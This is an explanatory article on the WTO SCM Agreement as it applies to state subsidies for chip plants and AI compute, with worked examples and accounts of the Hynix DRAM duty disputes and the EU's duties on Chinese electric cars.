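# WTO subsidy rules and state support for semiconductors and AI computing power

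## How WTO subsidy rules work

Governments in Asia, Europe and North America pay companies to make semiconductors at home, and many now also help pay for AI compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. A leading-edge chip plant can cost more than $20 billion and its equipment soon becomes outdated, so companies build few and put them where suppliers and engineers already are, above all in Taiwan and South Korea. Governments elsewhere worry that a war, an earthquake or an export ban would cut off chips that their carmakers and armies need. They also expect a new plant to lead to more trained workers and attract suppliers. Chipmakers cannot charge for these wider benefits, so they will not pay to provide them. For AI compute, ministers add that universities and young companies cannot afford machines as large as those the biggest developers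 own.

Other governments object to these subsidies because they can harm their own producers. A subsidised plant can sell below the price an unsubsidised rival needs, and because different companies' memory chips are close substitutes, a small price difference shifts large orders. Subsidies also draw investment from one country to another, and when several governments match each other's offers, taxpayers may end up funding too many plants. The main international limits on subsidies are in the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Agreement), a treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, it took effect on 1 January 1995, has no expiry date and binds every WTO member. It covers only goods, not services such as rented computing power.

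When one member challenges another's subsidy, a panel, usually of three people chosen for that case, first decides whether there is a financial contribution, whether the recipient gets a benefit and whether the subsidy is specific. It then asks whether the subsidy is of a banned kind or has done harm. The agreement's text, on the *WTO* page of the US Commerce Department's Trade Compliance Center, follows the same order. Suppose, for example, that Northland, an invented country, gives a chipmaker $2 billion towards an $8 billion memory-chip plant, and Eastland, whose own companies make memory chips, complains.

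### Financial contribution

Article 1 lists four forms of financial contribution. A government makes one when it:

- transfers money directly, as with a grant, a loan or a purchase of shares, or takes on a liability that may lead to such a transfer, as with a loan guarantee;
- gives up revenue otherwise due to it, for example through a tax credit;
- provides goods or services other than general infrastructure, or buys goods;
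- pays into a funding mechanism, or entrusts or directs a private body to do any of these things.

Income or price support also counts, although it is not one of the four forms. Northland's $2 billion is a grant, so the panel in this case has little to decide. Other designs would take longer to assess. A public road to the industrial district would be general infrastructure, which the definition excludes, but a water-treatment works that serves only the chip plant would probably be covered.

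Much of the litigation is about whether a contribution came from a government or a "public body", as the rules require. In a 2011 ruling on US duties against Chinese goods, the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, held that a public body is an entity with governmental authority, and that state ownership alone does not prove such authority. A state-owned bank or investment fund therefore does not automatically qualify. The test is awkward to apply to China, where the boundary between private and state involvement in companies is uniquely blurred, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The US, the EU and Japan announced in December 2017 that they would work together on the problem. They have since proposed banning more types of subsidy and reversing the burden of proof for certain others, so that the accused government would have to show that the subsidy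 did not harm trade.

The payer must also be "within the territory of a Member", and members disagree about what that phrase means. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) describes a dispute over EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel. A panel found in October 2025 that the duties broke the SCM Agreement, and the US and the EU both objected to its treatment of subsidies that cross borders. The American envoy argued that the injury is the same whether the money comes from the exporting country or from a third country, in this case China, and that the agreement refers to a contribution by "a government", not by the exporter's own. China replied that the territorial limit is a core part of the definition. If the panel's reading prevails, it will be hard to apply the agreement to a chip plant in one country that another country's state fund has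 paid for.

### Benefit

A financial contribution is a subsidy only if it leaves the recipient better off than the market would have. Article 14 details how to make this comparison in countervailing duty investigations, and the Appellate Body adopted the same market test for WTO disputes in a 1999 case about Canadian aircraft.

The benefit of Northland's $2 billion grant is the full amount, because no investor would give the chipmaker that money for nothing. If Northland had lent the money instead, the benefit would be the difference between what the chipmaker pays on the loan and what it would pay on a comparable commercial loan it could actually get. If the government charged 3 percent and a bank would charge 8 percent, the benefit would be $100 million a year while the full sum is outstanding. The same calculation applies to a loan guarantee, with an adjustment for fees.

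Share purchases are harder to assess because investigators have to work out what private investors would have thought at the time. A purchase confers no benefit if the decision fits the usual practice of private investors in that country, including those who supply risk capital, so a government that buys shares in a chipmaker can argue that a venture fund would have done the same. Providing land, electricity or other inputs confers a benefit if the government charges less than adequate remuneration, which investigators judge against prevailing market conditions in the country of supply.

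### Specificity

Most SCM rules apply only to subsidies that are specific to a company, an industry or a group of either. Northland's law explicitly reserves the money for semiconductor makers, and a limit of that kind makes a subsidy specific under Article 2.

Northland could have tried a broader law, such as a 25 percent tax credit for any company that builds a factory worth more than $100 million. If eligibility is automatic and the criteria are neutral, economic and verifiable, the credit is not specific on its face. Under Article 2.1(c), a panel may still consider whether only a limited number of enterprises use the credit, whether certain enterprises are its predominant users, whether some receive disproportionately large amounts, and how officials used their discretion, including how often they turned applicants down. If chipmakers took four-fifths of the credit year after year in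 a country with a varied economy, Eastland would have a good argument that it is specific in fact. Its case would be weaker against a new programme in a country with few industries, because the panel must take account of how long the programme has run and how diverse the economy is.

A subsidy is also specific if a government limits it to certain enterprises in a designated region. Setting a generally applicable tax rate does not count as a specific subsidy, even if a province or city sets the rate.

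### Prohibited subsidies

Article 3 bans subsidies that are conditional on export performance or on the use of domestic over imported goods. The complainant does not have to prove harm.

Northland's grant is not prohibited under Article 3. It carries no export condition. The plant will probably sell most of its chips abroad, but a footnote to Article 3 says that a subsidy is not an export subsidy merely because the recipient exports. The facts would have to show that the grant was tied to actual or expected exports. Article 3 also doesn't prohibit requiring the chipmaker to build in Northland to get the money, because a condition to produce at home is not, by itself, a condition to use domestic goods. Almost every chip programme depends on this distinction, which the Appellate Body drew in 2017 in a dispute over Washington State's tax breaks for Boeing.

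### Actionable subsidies and adverse effects

A specific subsidy outside the Article 3 ban is actionable, which means that Northland may pay it and Eastland can object only by proving one of the three adverse effects in Article 5: injury to Eastland's domestic industry, the loss of benefits that Eastland could expect under the GATT (the WTO's general agreement on trade in goods), or serious prejudice to Eastland's interests. All three are commercial, so a subsidy that led rival AI developers to cut corners on safety would not count under Article 5 unless it also caused commercial harm of this kind.

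Serious prejudice is the widest of the three, because it reaches sales outside the complainant's own market. Suppose Northland's plant opens and sells memory modules at $27 in a third country where Eastland's companies charge $30, and a server maker there switches supplier. Under Article 6.3, Eastland can argue that the subsidy caused significant price undercutting, kept prices from rising or lowered them, or made its companies lose sales. It can also argue that the subsidy displaced its exports from the third country or from Northland itself. Eastland can show displacement from a third country even if Northland's market share there stayed the same or shrank, as long as that share would have been smaller without the subsidy.

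Such cases are difficult because Eastland must show what would have happened without the subsidy, and memory prices rise and fall steeply whatever governments do. Northland will argue that a glut explains the lower price, or that the chipmaker would have built the same plant without the grant. The second argument is a good defence if company records support it, even if a minister told voters that the grant brought the plant. Article 6.7 also rules out a finding of displacement where the complaining country restricts exports of the product, or where a strike or disaster has substantially cut its supply. If Eastland bars its companies from selling certain chips to a market, it therefore cannot claim that Northland's subsidy displaced those chips there.

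Eastland can sometimes complain before the plant opens, because serious prejudice includes a threat of serious prejudice. But a government that complains this early has little sales data to use as evidence.

For the agreement's first five years, serious prejudice was presumed under Article 6.1 when subsidies exceeded 5 percent of a product's value, covered an industry's operating losses or forgave debt to the government. The subsidising country then had to show that none of the listed trade effects had followed. Northland's $2 billion, spread evenly over ten years of sales at $3 billion a year, comes to about 6.7 percent, enough to trigger the presumption. Members let Article 6.1 lapse at the end of 1999. The American, European and Japanese proposal to reverse the burden of proof would restore part of it.

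### One changed condition

Suppose Northland adds a clause to the grant contract requiring the plant to buy at least 30 percent of its silicon wafers from wafer makers in Northland. The grant is otherwise unchanged, but it is now a prohibited subsidy. Article 3 applies even if the local-content condition is only one of several. Eastland no longer needs its price data to show harm. It also doesn't need to prove that the subsidy is specific, because Article 2.3 automatically treats any prohibited subsidy as specific.

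Article 3 prohibits a grant with the wafer clause regardless of the grant's size. Without the clause, even a $20 billion grant may comply with WTO rules. Developing countries were exempt from the ban on local-content conditions for five years, and the least developed countries for eight, but both exemptions expired long ago.

The wafer clause also breaks the GATT. Article III:4 requires governments to treat imported products no less favourably than like domestic products in the rules that affect their sale, purchase, transport, distribution or use. A rule that pushes a plant towards Northland's wafers treats imported wafers less favourably. Article III:4 does not prohibit the original grant, even though money for Northland's chipmaker puts foreign chipmakers at a disadvantage, because Article III:8(b) allows governments to pay subsidies exclusively to domestic producers.

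In 1997, in a dispute over Canadian magazines, the Appellate Body read the exception in Article III:8(b) as covering only subsidies that a government pays out of its revenue. Cheap postage for Canadian titles did not qualify, and neither does a lower sales tax on home-made goods. The payment must also go to producers. In 1958 a GATT panel found against Italy for offering cheap credit to farmers who bought Italian tractors. So Northland may pay its chipmaker directly, but it may not tax Northland's chips more lightly than imported ones or pay customers to prefer them. Even a payment that the exception permits must still comply with the SCM Agreement. A government that fails either test may try to plead the GATT's security exception.

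### The lapsed shelter for research, regions and the environment

The agreement once listed specific subsidies that nobody could challenge in the ordinary way. USTR, the office that runs American trade policy, describes the design as a traffic light, with red for prohibited subsidies, yellow for actionable ones and green for non-actionable ones. Article 8 set out the green category, which included three kinds of tightly limited aid.

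A government could cover up to 75 percent of the cost of industrial research, meaning a planned search for knowledge useful in new products or processes. It could cover up to 50 percent of the cost of "pre-competitive development", which ran as far as a first prototype unfit for commercial use. A project that spanned both could receive the average of the two, or 62.5 percent where both ceilings applied in full. The money could pay only for listed items, such as research staff and the instruments and buildings used solely for the research.

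Regional aid had to go to a disadvantaged region under a general development policy. The government had to show that, measured over three years, either the region's income or output per head was no higher than 85 percent of the national average, or its unemployment rate was at least 110 percent of the national average. Within the region, the aid could not favour particular enterprises. Environmental aid could cover up to 20 percent of the cost of adapting existing facilities to new legal requirements, and only once.

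Northland's plant would not have fitted the research category even in 1998. A pilot line that tests a new manufacturing process might have, but only if it could not be converted to commercial production, and chip companies rarely build pilot lines with that restriction. Members also had to notify the WTO of a programme in advance for it to be protected. Even then, another member that suffered serious damage that was difficult to repair could take the matter to the WTO's subsidies committee.

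Under Article 31, Article 8 was to expire after five years unless members extended it, and they did not. USTR notes that only non-specific subsidies have been non-actionable since the end of 1999. Research grants to chipmakers are therefore treated like grants for a factory, which are lawful until another member proves harm. The status of university research is less clear. A footnote to Article 8 placed fundamental research by universities and research institutes outside the whole agreement, and lawyers can argue about whether the footnote still applies now that the article has lapsed.

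### What a complainant can win

Eastland can bring a WTO dispute or impose a countervailing duty, an extra import duty that offsets the subsidy. It may pursue both at once, but it can obtain only one form of relief for the subsidy's effects in its own market.

A dispute begins with consultations, and the timetable depends on the type of subsidy.

| | Prohibited subsidy | Actionable subsidy |
|---|---|---|
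| Eastland must prove | The export or local-content condition | Adverse effects |
| Consultations before it can seek a panel | 30 days | 60 days |
| Panel report to all members | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Appeal | 30 days, at most 60 | 60 days, at most 90 |
| If Eastland wins, Northland must | Withdraw the subsidy without delay | Remove the adverse effects or withdraw the subsidy |
| If Northland does not comply | "Appropriate" countermeasures | Countermeasures in proportion to the adverse effects, after six months |

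An accused government can refuse the first request for a panel, but a second request leads to one automatically. The US refused Brazil's request for a panel on new American duties in November 2026 (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

Under the WTO's deadlines, a dispute over an actionable subsidy takes about sixteen months from the request for consultations to the point where Eastland may retaliate. That includes an appeal but not the wait for meetings. Real cases take much longer. Indonesia opened its complaint about the EU's steel duties in January 2023 and waited until October 2025 for the panel's report alone.

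The remedies generally apply only to future conduct. If Eastland wins, Northland must change what it does from then on, but no one pays Eastland's chipmakers for the contracts they lost during the case. Countermeasures are usually higher tariffs on Northland's goods, which put pressure on Northland but do not directly benefit the injured companies. These remedies suit a subsidy paid every year but work poorly for a chip plant grant, which has already been spent on construction and equipment by the time a panel reports. In 2000, one compliance panel went further and interpreted "withdraw the subsidy" as requiring an Australian maker of car leather to repay a grant in full. Many governments criticised the ruling, and later panels have not followed it.

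Eastland does not need the WTO's permission to impose a countervailing duty. Its authorities investigate, normally after an application from the domestic industry. The companies that support the application must produce more than those that oppose it, and must account for at least a quarter of domestic output. The authorities must find a subsidy, material injury (or the threat of it) and a causal link between the two. They must not attribute to imports any injury caused by falling demand or new technology. They have a year to finish, or eighteen months at most, but can impose provisional duties from sixty days into the investigation, for up to four months. They must drop the case if the subsidy is below 1 percent of the product's value or, for a developing country's goods, if it does not exceed 2 percent. The final duty may not exceed the subsidy per unit, which investigators calculate by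 dividing the benefit across the goods sold. The agreement encourages a lower duty if that would be enough to remove the injury.

So the duty is quicker and more certain than a dispute, but it applies only to imports and does not help Eastland's sales in Northland or in third countries. Many chips also enter a country already inside a phone or a server, and a duty on memory chips does not apply to those.

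Both remedies depend on information that the subsidising government holds. Members must notify the WTO of their specific subsidies by 30 June each year, giving the form, amount, purpose and duration of each. If a government leaves one out, another member can ask about it and then raise it in the subsidies committee, but Article 25 sets no penalty for failing to notify.

### Appeals into the void

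The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals in trade disputes since December 2019. It has seven seats, and three members hear each case. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so one country can block an appointment. The US began doing so in 2017, and by December 2019 fewer than three members remained. By December 2020 there were none, according to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body* by METI, Japan's trade ministry.

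METI lists five American complaints about the Appellate Body, some about procedure and some about the extent of its power: it ignored its 90-day deadline, let its own members finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on issues that were not needed to resolve a dispute, reviewed the meaning of domestic law, and treated its own reports as precedent. In November 2026 the US told other WTO members that it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body departing from the agreements. The WTO reports that at the same meeting Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the Appellate Body's seats. This was the 102nd such proposal, and the US again refused to agree.

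Because the WTO's appeals court is empty, a government that loses a subsidy case can block the ruling by appealing. Under the SCM Agreement, members adopt a panel report within 30 days of its circulation unless a party appeals. An appeal that no one can hear stays pending, so the report never becomes binding and the winner cannot get authority to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Kanth reported that the US, which keeps the court's seats empty, filed one in February 2026 after a panel upheld Chinese claims against certain tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate and energy law. The EU and Indonesia both appealed in the steel case as well. Such appeals favour the government that has already acted, whether by paying subsidies or by imposing countervailing duties.

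Governments still use panels. They opened 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* examined the panel reports issued since the Appellate Body's collapse and found that panels still follow its earlier rulings, so the definitions above still apply in practice. Governments can also bargain over a report. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the WTO to delay adopting a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles while they seek a settlement.

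In 2020, some members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), using a provision of the WTO's dispute rules that lets two parties agree to arbitration. Appeals between participants go to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, whose decisions are binding. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to European Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026).

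The arrangement works only when both sides of a dispute belong to it. Otherwise, an appeal can still go into the void, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains. China, the EU and its member states, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore all take part. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), the participants' joint statement of March 2026, does not include the US, South Korea, Taiwan or India, and the September count leaves room for only one addition, Cambodia. A European complaint about Chinese chip subsidies could therefore end in a binding ruling, but a Chinese complaint about American subsidies could do so only if the US chose to accept the result. The same applies to any case that South Korea or Taiwan might lose.

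The WTO's dispute settlement system seems unlikely to be repaired soon. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) describes reform of the system as no more than a "footnote" at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026. Members did hold an information session that October on a simpler fix, which would make panel reports final and remove appeals.

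## Countervailing duties on Korean memory chips and Chinese electric cars

In the 2000s the US, the EU and Japan imposed countervailing duties on chips from Hynix Semiconductor, a South Korean maker of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory in computers. South Korea challenged each duty at the WTO. The rulings set out when a loan from a private bank counts as a government subsidy, a question that has come up again in a dispute over the EU's 2024 duties on Chinese electric cars.

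### The Hynix bailouts

In 2001 the world's memory makers were producing more chips than they could sell, and Hynix was close to bankruptcy. It had accounted for almost 4 percent of Korean exports the year before, according to Crowley and Palmeter (2009), in *Japan*, an article on the last of the three disputes. American investigators later examined four transactions that kept Hynix going. The Appellate Body's report on the American duty, the WTO's *United States* (2005), describes them:

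- In December 2000 a group of banks lent Hynix 800 billion won to repay short-term debt that fell due early the next year.
- Under a programme run by the state-owned Korea Development Bank, Hynix redeemed 20 percent of its bonds maturing in 2001. The bank bought the other 80 percent, and Hynix replaced them with new bonds. The bank kept a tenth of the new bonds, Hynix's creditors took a fifth, and investors bought the rest in partly guaranteed bundles.
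- In May 2001 a council of 17 major creditors extended Hynix's loans and agreed that it would issue convertible bonds and shares.
- In October 2001 creditors swapped almost 3 trillion won of debt for shares and forgave another 1.45 trillion won. Some also made new loans.

Hynix defaulted again within a year. In December 2002 its creditors swapped a further 1.86 trillion won of debt for shares and postponed repayment of 3.29 trillion won until the end of 2006. They cut the interest payable on the postponed debt from 6.5 to 3.5 percent and added the difference to the amount owed.

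Micron, an American rival of Korean memory chip makers, had asked for an investigation. The US and the EU imposed countervailing duties on Korean memory chips in August 2003, and Japan followed in January 2006.

| | US | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rate for Hynix | 44.29% | 34.8% | 27.2% |
| WTO dispute | DS296 | DS299 | DS336 |
| Rate after the WTO ruling | 44.29% | 32.9% | 9.1% |
| Duty ended | August 2008 | December 2007 | April 2009 |

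Samsung, the other Korean company in the American and European investigations, was subject to neither duty. The US calculated Samsung's subsidy at 0.04 percent, too low to justify a duty, and the EU set the company's rate at zero.

### Entrustment or direction

Loans from the Korea Development Bank raised little difficulty because it was plainly a public body, but many of Hynix's lenders were private banks. A private bank's loan is a financial contribution by the government only if the government "entrusts or directs" the bank to make it. Without this rule, a government could escape the SCM Agreement by getting private banks to lend the money. But if the rule were too loose, any loan that a finance minister welcomed could count as a subsidy.

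The panel in the American case equated entrusting with delegation and directing with command. The Appellate Body found both definitions too narrow. It held that a government entrusts a private body by giving it responsibility for a task, and directs a private body by exercising authority over it. Either can happen informally. The Appellate Body expected most cases to involve a threat or an inducement. Policy statements, mere encouragement and side effects of ordinary regulation are not enough.

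The private body must also carry out the task. Korea First Bank came under government pressure but refused to join the bond programme. According to the Appellate Body, a refusal does not by itself prove that the government gave no direction, but a bank that provides nothing has made no financial contribution, so there is no subsidy to countervail.

The US Department of Commerce had no written order from Seoul to the banks, but it inferred from many smaller facts that the government had a policy of saving Hynix, had enough influence over the creditors to carry it out, and had at times pressured them. It therefore treated virtually all the creditors except Citibank as entrusted or directed by the government, including banks in which the state held few shares or none.

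Some of the evidence was ambiguous. The financial regulator had raised the limit on how much a bank could lend to one borrower, which allowed banks to lend Hynix more. An official attended a creditors' meeting to urge the banks to do what they had resolved to do, although Korea disputed which agency the official came from. Kookmin Bank's internal papers gave nine reasons for joining the December 2000 loan, eight of them commercial and one a government policy on troubled companies. The bank also warned American investors in a prospectus that government policy might lead it to make loans it would otherwise refuse. Regulators had threatened to fine Hana Bank if it did not provide emergency money, but the money was for Hyundai Petrochemical, another company in Hynix's former group.

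### Why the Appellate Body reversed the panel

The panel ruled for Korea in February 2005. It accepted that the government wanted to save Hynix and could influence the banks, but it did not think the evidence showed that the government had used that influence on every bank in all four transactions.

The Appellate Body reversed this finding four months later, mainly because the panel had asked whether each piece of evidence proved entrustment or direction by itself, which Commerce had never claimed. The panel should have considered whether the evidence as a whole supported that inference. A higher lending limit and a threat to Hana Bank over a petrochemical company each prove little about Hynix on their own. But if a government had a policy of rescuing Hynix and had already threatened a bank to make it rescue a related company, an investigator might reasonably infer that it also pressed banks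 to help Hynix.

The panel made two other mistakes. It refused to look at some documents in Commerce's file because the published decision had not cited them. It also faulted Commerce for overlooking a mediation between Hynix's creditors, although nothing in the file would reasonably have alerted Commerce to it. The Appellate Body concluded that the panel had in effect redone the investigation, when its job was to review whether Commerce had explained its findings adequately.

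The Appellate Body did not decide whether the American finding was right. It said that doing so would have required it to examine the evidence afresh and settle points the two sides had not argued. It also has no power to send a case back to a panel. IndustryWeek reported that the duty stayed at 44 percent and that Rob Portman, then the US Trade Representative, welcomed the decision as a turnaround. The panel had also found fault with the American injury finding. Prusa points out in *US*, a comment on the case, that the US did not appeal that part, so Korea kept that win.

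The ruling makes hidden subsidies easier to countervail, which seems right, since a government that wants to conceal its role will not send banks written orders. It also gives investigators considerable freedom, because there will nearly always be circumstantial evidence in a country where the state owns large stakes in banks and regulators talk to lenders every week. A panel can require investigators to address other explanations, including commercial ones, but it cannot reject their conclusion simply because it would have weighed the evidence differently.

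### What a private lender would have done

The EU reopened its case in 2006 to examine the second rescue. *Council Regulation (EC) No 320/2008* (2008) sets out stronger evidence than the Americans had. Creditors with 75 percent of the votes had to approve a rescue, and the Korean government held more than a fifth of the shares in institutions that together had at least that many votes. The regulation also cites evidence that officials wanted all communication about Hynix to be oral so that nobody could trace it. The banks' files showed that they rated Hynix as in default. They had written off 80 to 90 percent of the debt they were extending, and they valued their new Hynix shares at about a fifth of what they had paid.

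The banks replied that they were trying to recover as much of their existing loans as possible. They thought Hynix was worth more as a going concern than in liquidation, and a report by Deutsche Bank and the lead creditor had recommended restructuring. Hynix therefore argued that investigators should compare the banks with a private creditor that had already lent it money. The Council instead asked whether a private investor would have put money into Hynix, and found that none would. It added that the banks were exposed in 2002 only because of the subsidised rescue in 2001. Hynix also pointed out that it had been profitable since 2005 and that its creditors had sold their shares at a considerable profit, but the Council answered that Hynix had survived because of the subsidies.

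Crowley and Palmeter show that the two tests should often give the same answer. In their example, a failing company will be worth $100 if someone saves it and nothing otherwise, and a $10 investment has an even chance of saving it. The owner should invest, because $10 buys an expected $50. An outsider with the same information should also invest $10 in return for a large enough share of the company. A fifth would be enough to break even (they calculate a quarter, because they value the company after subtracting the $10). Neither decision depends on what the owner spent earlier. The tests can give different answers when insiders know more than outsiders, which is quite possible in a high-technology business. An outsider's refusal to invest is then weaker evidence of government pressure. Crowley and Palmeter would require the party challenging the duty to prove that insiders knew more.

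The size of the benefit was also in dispute. In its first investigation, the EU had treated rolled-over loans as grants. The WTO panel in DS299 objected that a loan is worth less to a company than a grant of the same amount, because the company has to repay it. The EU lowered its duty slightly after the ruling, and for the second rescue it worked out the interest rate a private lender would have charged.

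The calculation assumes that a lender wants the same expected return from a risky borrower as from a safe one. A safe Korean company paid 10.43 percent a year, so each won lent to it would grow to about 1.35 won over three years. Allowing for a 0.33 percent chance of default, the lender could expect about 1.34 won. A company in Hynix's condition had a 54.86 percent chance of defaulting within three years, and so a 45.14 percent chance of repaying. To give the lender the same 1.34 won on average, it would have to promise 1.34 ÷ 0.4514, or about 2.97 won, which is 43.8 percent a year. Hynix was paying 3.5 percent, and the Council turned the gap of 40.3 percentage points into a duty rate of 23.7 percent. The formula assumes that a lender recovers nothing after a default, which overstates the benefit if creditors usually get some of their money back.

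### How the duties ended

None of this raised the European duty, because the benefit of the subsidies was running out. The Council had spread the 2001 subsidies over five years, the normal depreciation period for assets in the semiconductor industry, so they expired on 1 January 2006. The benefit from the cheap loans had ended in July 2005, when Hynix refinanced its debt on commercial terms. Only the second swap of debt for shares remained, worth 6.8 percent of Hynix's sales, and it expired at the end of 2007. By the Council's own figures, importers therefore paid far more in 2006 and 2007 than the remaining subsidy justified. In April 2008 the Council repealed the duty and allowed refunds back to 31 December 2007.

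Japan lost at the WTO on a similar point. USTR's *Countervailing Duties on Dynamic Random Access Memories from Korea* summarises the rulings of July and November 2007. Japan's investigators had assigned some of the October 2001 benefit to 2001 to 2005, so by their own timetable that part of the subsidy was over when Japan began charging the duty in January 2006. Under Article 19.4 of the SCM Agreement, a duty may not exceed the subsidy that investigators have found to exist.

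Japan also failed to show properly that the December 2002 rescue had conferred a benefit. The Appellate Body again faulted a panel for not considering the evidence as a whole. It reversed the panel's finding on whether the government had directed the rescue, but again could not complete the analysis. Crowley and Palmeter note that Korea still had no final answer on this point 21 months after opening the case.

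An arbitrator gave Japan until 1 September 2008 to comply, and Japan cut the duty from 27.2 to 9.1 percent. Korea asked for a second panel to decide whether the cut was enough. Japan opened its own review of the subsidies on 15 October, according to METI, and announced the following April that it would end the duty. Shine's *Japan to lift tariff on S. Korean chips* gave the end date as 23 April 2009, about two months before the second panel expected to finish. Japan's official reason was that Hynix no longer received subsidies, according to IndustryWeek's *Japan to Scrap Chip Tariff on Hynix* (2009). An official quoted in IBTimes' *Japan to scrap tariff on S.Korea's Hynix chips* said that the duty could return if Hynix obtained new state-led support and Japanese companies complained.

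The American duty faded in much the same way. The US Department of Commerce's *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors from the Republic of Korea* (2009) found that Hynix's subsidy rate for 2007 was too small to count. A later department review covered imports only up to 10 August 2008, the day before the duty's fifth anniversary.

In the Japanese case, Korea lost an argument that could matter for later duties on chips. Article 15.5 requires investigators to show that subsidised imports are causing injury "through the effects of subsidies". Korea argued that investigators must therefore ask what Hynix would have exported, and at what price, without the subsidy. The Appellate Body held that they need only show that the subsidised imports cause injury. Crowley and Palmeter think this is a mistake. If an imported chip sells for 50 percent less than the domestic one and the subsidy accounts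 for 5 points of the difference, the import would still be 45 percent cheaper without the subsidy, and domestic producers would probably suffer just as much. On the Appellate Body's reading, the importing country may impose the duty anyway, although only up to the amount of the subsidy. The objection is especially strong for memory chips, because a worldwide glut can push producers into losses whether or not one of them has been subsidised.

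### Turning a grant into a duty rate

A chipmaker receives a grant once but uses the plant for years, so investigators have to decide how much of the grant belongs to each year's sales. Under the American rules, in eCFR's *Allocation of benefit to a particular time period*, the Department of Commerce normally spreads a grant over the average useful life of the industry's equipment. It treats share purchases, debt forgiveness and swaps of debt for shares in the same way. A negotiating paper circulated by the WTO gives the formula:

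A = [y/n + (y − (y/n)(k − 1)) × d] ÷ (1 + d)

Here A is the benefit assigned to year k, y is the grant, n is the number of years and d is the discount rate. The first term, y/n, is an equal share of the grant. The second term adds a year's interest on the part of the grant not yet assigned to earlier years. Dividing by 1 + d adjusts for the company having the money from the start of the first year.

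For a $1 billion grant spread over five years at a discount rate of 8 percent, each year's equal share is $200 million and the first year's interest is $80 million. Dividing their sum, $280 million, by 1.08 gives about $259 million. If the company's sales are $5 billion, the subsidy rate is 5.2 percent, and an importer would pay a duty of $5.20 on every $100 of chips.

| Year | Benefit assigned | Share of $5 billion in sales |
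|---|---|---|
| 1 | $259 million | 5.2% |
| 2 | $244 million | 4.9% |
| 3 | $230 million | 4.6% |
| 4 | $215 million | 4.3% |
| 5 | $200 million | 4.0% |

The five amounts add up to about $1.15 billion because the company had use of the money in the meantime. Discounted at 8 percent to the first year, they are worth exactly $1 billion.

The result depends on the discount rate and on how the subsidy is spread over time. Commerce normally uses the rate the company pays on long-term loans, but it uses a higher rate if it considers the company uncreditworthy. At 20 percent, the first-year benefit would be $333 million, or 6.7 percent of sales. The EU's first Hynix investigation used a simpler method, dividing the subsidy into five equal parts and adding 7 percent interest to each. By that method, the same grant would give a benefit of $214 million, or 4.3 percent of sales, every year.

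Commerce normally assigns tax exemptions and cheap electricity entirely to the year the company receives them. A $1 billion tax exemption would therefore produce a rate of 20 percent for one year and zero afterwards, unless someone persuaded Commerce that the exemption was a one-off or tied to capital equipment.

The subsidy rate depends as much on the company's sales as on the grant. Under eCFR's *Calculation of ad valorem subsidy rate and attribution of subsidy*, Commerce normally divides a domestic subsidy by the company's total sales, at home and abroad, and does not tie it to a particular plant. If the company has factories in several countries, Commerce normally counts only sales of goods made in the country that gave the subsidy. With $50 billion of such sales, the $1 billion grant gives a first-year rate of about 0.5 percent. That is below the SCM Agreement's 1 percent threshold,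 so the authorities would have to drop the case. Large chipmakers can therefore receive very large grants without facing a duty. A company in a slump would face a higher rate. If its sales fell from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, the rate would double to 10.4 percent.

### The EU's duties on Chinese electric cars

The European Commission imposed duties on battery electric cars made in China through European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2754* (2024), dated 29 October 2024. They last five years and come on top of the ordinary car tariff. Omnitrans' *EU imposes final countervailing duties on electric vehicles from China* lists the main rates, and CustomsLookup's *EU anti-dumping duties on Chinese electric vehicles 2025–2026* (2026) adds those for Tesla and for companies that did not cooperate. (Despite that title, the duties offset subsidies. Anti-dumping duties are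 for goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices.)

| Company | Countervailing duty |
|---|---|
| Tesla (cars made in China) | 7.8% |
| BYD | 17.0% |
| Geely | 18.8% |
| Other companies that cooperated | 20.7% |
| SAIC | 35.3% |
| Companies that did not cooperate | 35.3% |

The Commission counted subsidies along the whole supply chain, including cheap loans from state-controlled banks, land and batteries supplied below market prices, and tax relief. It found that subsidised imports threatened to injure European carmakers, not that they had already done so. The SCM Agreement allows a duty on that basis but requires special care. The injury must be imminent, and investigators must rely on facts such as a rapid rise in imports or spare capacity in the exporting country. A finding of threat lets a government act before factories close, but it is easier to dispute because it rests on a forecast.

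An exporter can avoid a duty by promising to charge a minimum price that removes the injury, if the importing authority accepts the offer. The SCM Agreement calls these promises undertakings, and Brussels and Beijing have negotiated over them. Suppose BYD sells a car to a European importer for €25,000. The 17 percent duty adds €4,250, which goes to public budgets. If BYD instead promises to charge at least €29,250, the importer pays the same total but BYD keeps the extra €4,250, so an exporter would prefer an undertaking. The authority then has to check that the exporter does not return the difference through discounts on other models. Minimum prices suit memory chips less well, because chip prices can change so much in a few months that a fixed minimum soon becomes either too low to have any effect or too high for the chips to sell.

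The European Commission has amended its duties once, on 9 February 2026, after a partial review (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/330*, 2026).

China requested WTO consultations on 4 November 2024 (DS630). USTR's *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China* lists China's claims, which cover nearly every stage of the investigation. China disputes that the payments were financial contributions, that they conferred a benefit and that they were specific, and it challenges the finding of threatened injury. Another claim concerns the rule for investigations that a government opens without an application from industry, as the Commission did here.

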